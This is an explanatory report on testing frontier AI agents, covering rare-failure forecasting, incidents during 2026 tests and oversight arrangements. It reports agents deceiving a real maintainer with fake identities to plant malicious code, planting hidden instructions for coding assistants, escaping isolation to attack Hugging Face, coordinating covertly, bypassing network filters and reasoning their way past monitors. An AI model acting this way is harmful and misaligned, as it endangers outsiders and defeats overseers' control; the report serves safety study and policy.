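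Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a developer can run many copies of a chatbot at once and can afford to generate millions of short answers. Butler and Finelli recognised that very low failure rates can be measurable when each test is much faster than real use. But an AI agent's task may take hours, and checking its work thoroughly may take even longer. For long tasks, developers will usually have to make modest safety claims or find evidence other than a count of runs without failures.

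### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

A test provides more information if testers measure how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), working mostly at Anthropic, developed a way to do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test question, they estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, instead of recording whether one particular answer was harmful. They then use the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of questions.

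The prediction uses extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually high or low values. The researchers convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Among the most dangerous questions, this score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

Suppose the worst of 100 questions has a 0.03% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1.8% chance. A line through these two points predicts about 14% for the worst of 10,000 questions and 37% for the worst of 100,000. A tester who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 questions would probably have seen no failures.

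Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the test sizes they tried. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the questions did so 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a model look safer than it is.

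Being within a factor of ten is impressive for such a long extrapolation, but it may not be accurate enough for a release decision. A forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%, and about one forecast in seven was further off than that. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence, which takes much less work than generating and checking thousands of full answers. In a smaller experiment with full answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst question would draw a harmful answer in more than half of attempts.

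The forecasts also assume that questions after release resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model's answers, and they extrapolated to sets at most 1,000 times larger than the test. A popular chatbot would require a much longer extrapolation. The line may bend beyond the range they checked. It also depends on only ten questions, so a different test set can change it considerably.

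A tester measuring these small probabilities may need thousands of answers to see a single failure. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, each appearance of that answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, where ordinary sampling would usually find no failures.

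The method needs access to the model's weights, which outside testers often lack, and Angell and colleagues tried it only on small models answering single questions. The altered model also has to fail in the same ways as the original. If the original model's rare insults use one word and the altered model prefers another, for example, testers could conclude that insults are far rarer than they are. This objection was posted with *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a 2026 LessWrong post about a related method.

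## Harm caused during testing

An agent can do harm during testing because it can affect anything its tools can reach. In 2026, agents under test attacked real companies and people. A developer that runs thousands of trials to look for a rare failure assumes that a failure during a trial hurts nobody, which is usually true of a chatbot answering test questions but may not be true of an agent. Developers also use new models inside the company before releasing them, so a model can do damage before its public release.

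### UK AISI's cyber test of July 2026

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a routine test to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. It put seven models through 122 runs in total, and in each run an agent had to solve a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, virtual machines separated the agents from the institute's other systems, but the institute deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet because they needed to download tools and a human attacker would have access too. The institute also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, because these filters could have hidden the models' abilities. Both choices were common practice.

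Agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. UK AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations, took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used those identities to pressure a maintainer to accept the code. It also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants.

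Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the malicious code and warned the maintainer. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* describes how the agent then altered the code, kept insisting that the maintainer accept it, and used a second fake account to defend itself. Demir did not realise he was arguing with an AI agent and began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on alert people.

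UK AISI discovered the problem on the morning of 28 July, three days after it began, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff found the malicious code, and within about an hour of the alert they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, so an agent that did not use Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer.

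The test was partly to blame, because a misconfigured prompt in some runs made the challenge look impossible to solve without going beyond it. But some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. UK AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, since this had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

The 10 runs also do not give a reliable failure rate of 8%, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

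### Why Mythos 5 kept attacking

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", meaning simulated characters in the exercise. To find out whether this was an honest mistake, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the incident for UK AISI with simulated tools that could not reach the internet (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Each replay started when the model was about to submit the malicious code, and gave it a summary of its earlier work. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the attack.

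After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when the researchers let it continue, it went on with the attack in every replay, even with all 16 clarifications. When they also added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only 3 of 25 replays. Explicit wording also helped in UK AISI's test of Astra.

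The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes argued that the date, 2026, showed the environment was artificial, although that was the real year. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue.

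Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". Lack of ability does not explain the invalid reasons, because Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did. The researchers suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, but their evidence is indirect because they lacked detailed information about the training.

One objection is that the maintainer in the replays really was simulated, so a model that noticed this would have been right to ignore the clarifications. The researchers left Astra out of their main analysis of the replays for this reason, but they think the problem had little effect on their main findings about Mythos 5. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays, compared with 0 to 13% for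 three other models.

UK AISI also tested eight models in 100 simulated cyber challenges to see whether the behaviour was more general.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

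The low rates are less reassuring than they look. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might have gone further if the attack had been easier. The newer Claude models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, but they also suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in 2% of runs. Their improvement may therefore come partly from recognising the test.

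The incident also weakens a common excuse for bad results in simulations, that the model knew nothing was real. In July, Mythos 5 wrongly believed that its surroundings were simulated, and OpenAI has found that models remarked that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal use. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are fake.

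### The break-in at Hugging Face

UK AISI's agents already had internet access, whereas the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face earlier that month were supposed to be isolated. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, the OpenAI agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in a server that handled requests for software packages, then reached the production systems that Hugging Face's customers rely on. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions.

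AI agents that cheat on a test can harm people who have nothing to do with it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated one such case. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

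Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July, four days later, that agents it was testing had probably been responsible.

### Tests that were connected by mistake

The Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found that its models had broken into three organisations, in incidents dating back to April. Two of the organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them. In one case, a model published a malicious software package in a public registry, and real computers downloaded and ran it.

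Anthropic later identified a fourth incident. In a much larger search, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, and Anthropic found no other case as serious. All four incidents happened in tests built by the security company Irregular. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it.

CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks* describes a similar problem that OpenAI had with an Irregular test on 29 July. The fictional target had the same name as a real website, which the model broke into. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers disclosed to the same fault in one test scenario. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite disclosures from Meta, about an outside company's cyber test of Muse Spark 1.1, and from Google, whose model gained unauthorised access to three outside systems.

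| Incident | Mechanical part | Behavioural part |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Some prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed | Agents deceived real people and tried to plant malicious code |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | A software flaw let agents out of an isolated test | Agents exploited the flaw, organised themselves and attacked another company |
| Anthropic and Irregular | A test meant to be offline had internet access | Models broke into real organisations |
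| OpenAI and Irregular | The same fault, and a fictional name that matched a real site | The model attacked the site while treating it as part of the test |

UK AISI's open internet connection is not in the mechanical column because it was a deliberate choice. The incidents also differ in how much the model contributed. In OpenAI's test with Irregular, the model had been told it was offline and attacked the name it had been given, so the same actions would have been harmless on a properly isolated network. The Hugging Face attack was much more behavioural, because the software flaw gave the agents an opportunity to attack but no reason to.

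The misconfiguration only partly explains Anthropic's cases. It let the models reach the internet, but Anthropic also found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards treating its targets as simulated. Fixing the network would not remove that bias, and the model might make the same mistake in ordinary work.

### Internal use before release

Employees may use a model for weeks before customers can, often on the company's own code and systems. UK AISI warned that harm can arise in such privileged settings as well as from public misuse. Testing that finishes just before release is too late to prevent harm from this internal use.

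Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review that Claude Mythos Preview had to undergo before the company used it more widely as an agent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. A one-day review probably could not have done much better, since it cannot include a task that lasts several days. OpenAI's model for long tasks also failed during use by employees in ways that earlier tests had missed.

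The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that developers should keep testing before deployment but rely more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Internal use fits that approach well, because the company can watch a small group of users and withdraw the model quickly. But internal use is a safe stage of testing only if the company limits what the model can reach, because an agent that leaks customers' data or attacks an outside website does the same damage whether an employee or a customer started it.

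A developer therefore needs an acceptance criterion for internal use as well as for release. OpenAI's "blocking" alignment evaluation is one such check. The internal criterion could be less strict than the one for release, since internal use involves fewer users and better monitoring, but it should be stricter about access to the company's own systems.

### Realism and containment

To bring out a model's full ability in a cyber test, testers give it what an attacker would have, including internet access, and switch off its filters. But this puts people at risk who never agreed to take part, such as Demir and the maintainer.

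The conflict between realistic testing and safety gets worse as models improve, because a more capable model needs a more realistic test to reveal its limits and can do more damage if the test goes wrong. UK AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and admitted that it did not reconsider this quickly enough as models became more capable.

Simulation protects outsiders but makes the results harder to interpret. In UK AISI's 100 simulated challenges, Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate might therefore be higher or lower on a real network. The July incident is more convincing evidence about Mythos 5 than any of the simulations because the model deceived real people, but no tester could reasonably set up such an experiment.

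A test can often omit the most dangerous kind of realism. UK AISI's agents needed the internet to download tools, not to open accounts or write to strangers. The institute could have supplied copies of the tools or allowed connections only to a short list of addresses. It already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations, which suggests full access was less essential here than it had seemed.

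Testers can also let a model attempt something harmful and block the action before it reaches anyone. They would learn that the model tried to deceive a maintainer, but not how it would respond if challenged, which seems an acceptable limitation. If the later behaviour matters, they can continue the episode in a simulation, as UK AISI did in its follow-up.

The Hugging Face attack began in a test that was meant to be isolated, so testers can't rely completely on any one barrier. As models become more capable, testers have a greater need for several barriers and a monitor that keeps working if one of them fails.

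### Pauses and new safeguards

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. By 1 October it had made three changes and could resume most of its testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It tightened its controls on internet access, and staff now have to justify giving a test that access. It also began monitoring tests while they run, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments. The institute promised to check that each task can be solved in the intended way, which addresses the misconfigured prompts.

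Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A developer that stops testing no longer learns how dangerous its models are, but these pauses were easier to justify than continuing with tests that might lead to attacks on more outsiders.

OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August, and in September it said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that an agent in a training run had got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Training, like testing and internal use, can therefore expose outsiders to an unreleased model.

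OpenAI restarted frontier training on 1 October without access to the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes the replacement, an "offline world" of stored web pages that agents can browse. To find weaknesses before they caused another incident, OpenAI had agents attack the new set-up. The agents found ways to break out of their virtual machines and pass messages to one another. OpenAI fixed the flaws and added checks for collaboration between models.

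The company plans to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not said what improvements would be enough.

### Ten practices from US agencies

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents on long tasks with little supervision. The National Law Review groups them into five stages.

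| Stage | Practices | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Prepare staff and the organisation to respond | Give agents only the access they need |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and protect the monitors | Stop agents from reaching the monitors and their logs |
| Respond | 5. Preserve and analyse evidence. 6. Limit or shut down the activity | Pause similar agents automatically |
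| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting | Replay the incident to check that the new controls would catch it |
| Report | 8. Work with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly | Tell organisations whose systems an agent compromised, even if they were not its final target |

The agencies advise testers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. The summer's incidents support this advice, since a single fault was often enough to expose an outside organisation. Restricting agents to approved addresses would have prevented much of what happened in UK AISI's test and Irregular's. It would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents attacked the barrier itself, so monitoring and a quick shutdown would have mattered more.

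Monitoring can fail if it relies on a model's account of what it is doing. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. The agencies recommend that both people and models from a different family verify the key facts. Such a check would be useful when Anthropic uses Claude to search Claude's own transcripts, since related models may accept the same invalid reasoning.

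The agencies also warn that if a developer simply resumes a training run after an incident, it might reward the behaviour that caused the incident or teach the model to hide that behaviour better. They recommend designing the recovery to avoid both.

The guidance is weakest on the decision to start testing. It calls for a risk assessment before training, testing or deployment, and lets the work begin once the organisation's leaders are satisfied with the risk. It sets no limit on acceptable risk, although outsiders who do not know a test is taking place may bear it.

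## Who runs the tests and who sees the results

The people a frontier model might harm rarely take part in testing it. They depend on developers, government bodies and private evaluators, all of whom may have reasons to prefer a particular result. A developer wants to sell the model, a government may want its own companies to stay ahead, and a private evaluator usually wants the developer to invite it back.

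A test's independence depends partly on who chooses it, what access and how much time the tester gets, who may publish the results, and who can act on them. A test may be more independent in some of these respects than in others. In 2024, for example, US AISI and UK AISI chose their own tests of OpenAI's o1 and published the scores, but only OpenAI could decide what to do about them.

### Levels of access

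A tester who can only send questions to a model learns much less than one who can examine how it works. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access, each combining what testers can do with the model and what the developer tells them about it.

| Level | What testers can do with the model | Information about the model | When it might be enough |
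|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "black box" | Send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
| 2, "grey box" | Also see some internals, such as the probability of each possible next token | Substantial | A model with a significant jump in ability |
| 3, "white box" | See all the internals and train the model further | Comprehensive | A very large jump in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

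Testers can run a serious test even with black-box access if the developer supplies a version with fewer safeguards. Seeing the model's written reasoning also helps them distinguish a refusal from a real inability. With grey-box access, testers can calculate how likely a particular harmful answer is instead of waiting for it to appear, as Jones and colleagues did to forecast rare failures. White-box access allows testers to train the model further to see whether it has abilities it was not showing, and to check its internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test. Information about the training helps at every level of access, because a good score means less if the model was trained on similar exercises.

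Outside testers may get anywhere from no time to more than 20 working days with a model before its release. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A few days may be enough to run existing tests, but they leave little time to design new ones or repeat a run that went wrong.

Developers have some good reasons to limit access. Testers who can see token probabilities may work out a model's size and parts of its design. A dishonest tester could use a version without refusals to plan a cyberattack, and a tester who works for several companies might carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, logs of everything a tester does, and interfaces that allow some study of the model's internals without handing over the weights. That seems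 right for grey-box access but less certain for white-box access, because some of the tools that would protect a developer's secrets are still too slow for very large models.

### The American testing centre

The US government's testing centre began under President Biden as US AISI. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can test models from five developers before and after release.

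The original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. The centre nevertheless published its results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and later an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Because no agreement required publication, officials could easily end it. By August 2026, members of Congress were asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing reports on the safety of AI systems.

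The centre was also short of money and leadership. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lost the post of director after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned a few months later, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

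In October, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news website The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been instructed to report informally to a White House office.

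Critics of the move worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others hope being closer to the president will bring the centre more money and influence. Both could happen. Officials who find a dangerous model may get a faster response if they work near someone who can act. But as long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it has found no problems, found some and kept them private, or stopped looking.

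### Executive Order 14409

In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave other agencies a larger role. The order covers the cyber abilities of AI models but not other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

Under the order, several agencies develop a classified benchmark and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. A developer can volunteer a model for this assessment while still working on it. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps to choose these partners, who use the model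 to strengthen their defences.

The order gives the government at most 30 days before a model's release to trusted partners, and the public release may be later still. An earlier version allowed 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Thirty days is much longer than UK AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the government might get less.

The government therefore chooses the test and may get enough time to run it properly, but the order gives it no new power to stop a release and explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The NSA's decision resembles part of an acceptance evaluation because it has a criterion, a threshold and someone to apply them, but a developer can still release a model that crosses the threshold.

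The Congressional Research Service warns that dangerous models could escape review if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short. It also notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. The model was probably Claude Fable 5. This shows that the government can sometimes intervene without a licensing scheme. Such intervention may be less predictable for developers than a licence with published conditions, because they don't know what result would lead to a suspension.

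The agencies finished the detailed framework by their deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the benchmark and thresholds were classified, but the framework itself was not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

### UK AISI's position

UK AISI also depends on companies to provide their models voluntarily, and it leaves release decisions to them. Unlike the American centre, as of late 2026 it publishes detailed results of tests it designed itself, including results that embarrass developers.

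The institute's simulated cyber challenge gave customers and other researchers a reason to doubt OpenAI's broad claim that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor. It also published a report on its own incident in July so that other testers could learn from its mistakes.

UK AISI published its full account of the Astra tests 25 days after the release. OpenAI's system card contained some of the institute's findings from the start, but OpenAI chose what to include. Outsiders therefore had little chance to use the institute's own report to question the release decision beforehand.

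Voluntary access also gives developers some influence over the institute. A company that disliked a report could offer less time or a less complete version of its next model. This might tempt an institute to soften its findings, although UK AISI's reports on Astra and Mythos 5 were critical. A legal right to test models before release would reduce the temptation. But it would also turn the institute from an expert adviser into something closer to a regulator, and companies might then share less with it.

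### The European Union's powers

European law gives public officials much more power. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across society. The law presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing such as red teaming. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

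These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model's source code. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

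A developer chooses and runs most of the tests and does not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so this is not a licensing system. The Commission's powers are more useful for checking a developer's evidence and correcting a bad decision later. That may be enough for a model on a company's own servers, which the company can switch off, but a correction would come too late for a model whose weights anyone can download.

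A voluntary Code of Practice describes one way for developers to meet their duties. Developers that sign it promise to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Signatories send detailed reports to the AI Office but publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The Code calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access, time and information, but does not specify what is appropriate. It refers to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to their three levels of access, starting with black-box access as best practice. If the Commission accepted that reading, a developer could in some cases satisfy the Code by letting outside evaluators query a model while telling them very little about it. That might be reasonable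 for a small update, but it would be a poor basis for evaluating a model as capable as Astra.

### California and the states that followed

The United States has no federal law that requires testing before release, but some states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They must report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

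SB 53 lets a developer choose all its own tests and does not require it to hire an outside evaluator. The state cannot block a release because of a poor result, but it can seek a penalty if a developer breaks its own framework or makes false statements about its risks. The law therefore encourages developers to be honest about their tests more than to run good ones.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53's approach, in which companies choose their own methods and public bodies check their claims. The report argues that AI changes so quickly that detailed rules might soon be useless, but that waiting could expose people to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to give lawmakers better evidence for later rules. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar approaches, Illinois through SB 315.

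California is currently better able to accept companies' claims than to check them. The Carnegie report recommends that the state strengthen its evaluation capacity and make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents. Expertise is scarce, and people move between the organisations involved. Of the report's contributors, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports. These moves do not show that anyone's work was biased, but they suggest that a state needs clear rules about conflicts of interest, because it may struggle to find experts with no ties to the companies they check.

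### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers also invite private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research to test their models. These organisations may have more experience with frontier models than a new government office, but the Associated Press notes that the large AI companies can limit the evaluators' access or stop using them.

Private evaluators have usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. Serious harm may happen before this testing, as in the attack on Hugging Face. The danger may depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every use. And a model may recognise that it is being tested.

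On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators, now known as embedded evaluators, work inside the company with roughly the same access as its employees. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. Apollo argues in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that these evaluators will achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if developers ignore their findings. It proposes that they try to confirm or disprove specific safety claims made by the developer and report the outcome publicly. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it hopes to do this work, but the proposal would give safety cases an outside reviewer who has seen the underlying evidence, which they often lack.

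In October, Anthropic gave this kind of access to a team from METR. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the six evaluators have desks, company equipment and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data or confidential legal advice. They also have no routine access to the design of the models, because evaluators may work for competitors too. Anthropic says it will generally try to share these details when they matter enough.

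METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require the removal of material only in narrow categories agreed in advance. If METR thinks the company has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed. Without this right, readers would have no way of knowing whether the cuts were reasonable.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of outside evaluators, with more freedom at each level. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest tier. It is therefore hard to interpret a claim that "independent evaluators" have examined a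 Claude model without knowing which tier they were in.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it. The company compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for a regulator with legal power over the bank, and the bank cannot send them away. METR's team, however, is at Anthropic by invitation, and it can warn the public about a bad decision but cannot prevent one.

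OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November, as the first phase of its own programme. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord, which requires much less than Altman promised. Later phases may give evaluators fuller access.

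METR now has teams or agreements at two of the leading companies, which could help it recognise when one is less careful than the other. But the public may also be relying on the same small organisation's judgement in both cases, so a mistake in METR's methods could affect both assessments.

### The White House accord

Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* reports that the one-page document lists four layers of control. Companies monitor their models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently. A committee of independent board members receives reports from both and oversees the arrangement.

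The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), though the signatories suggested that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time. It also names no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to examine, so two companies could both report a successful audit after very different checks.

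*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that on 3 December the companies met members of the task force, which had adopted its charter in October. CNA reported that they agreed on a set of dates.

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
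| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a first board committee meeting to review compliance |

These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its commitments. But a company could meet every date without changing how it tests a model, because the accord does not specify which findings should delay a release. The auditor is also due to be hired a month before the standards are due. An auditor hired in December could usefully help write the standards, but would then be checking controls against standards it helped design.

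The following table puts the five questions to the main arrangements, with access and time together.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tests | Access and time | Who publishes | Who can act on a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI agreements | The centre | Models before and after release | The centre, which has stopped | The developer |
| Executive Order 14409 | US agencies | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Nobody has to | The developer |
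| UK AISI | The institute | Voluntary, sometimes less than a week | The institute | The developer |
| EU AI Act | The developer, or the Commission if it investigates | The Commission can demand access | Mainly the developer, in summary | The developer and the Commission |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | No right of access for outside testers | The developer, in summary | The developer; the state can punish some breaches |
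| METR at Anthropic | METR | Close to an employee's, and continuing | METR, with limited cuts | Anthropic |
| White House accord | Each company and its auditor | Whatever they agree | Nobody has to | The company |

The most access and the most power belong to different organizations. METR can see far more of Anthropic's work than a visiting tester could, but it cannot stop a release. The Commission can order a model off the market but normally has little direct access to it. Combining access with power would be a considerable improvement. For example, embedded evaluators could have a duty to tell a regulator when they find that a developer's safety claim is false.

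### Reasons for secrecy

Some secrecy is necessary for a test to work, because developers may train their models on published questions, deliberately or by accident. A classified cyber benchmark may also contain working attacks or reveal which flaws the NSA knows about.

Publishing a detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would help attackers until the developer had fixed the weakness. Anthropic adds that some of the information evaluators need, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. In a voluntary scheme, a developer that expects an agency to publish its secrets can refuse to take part.

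Those reasons apply to test questions, methods of attack and trade secrets. They are much weaker for hiding the rules of a review or the fact that a model has failed it. The White House did not classify its framework, so the need to protect classified information cannot fully explain why it kept the document private. Officials may have wanted to revise the framework after talking to companies, but that would justify a delay better than continued silence.

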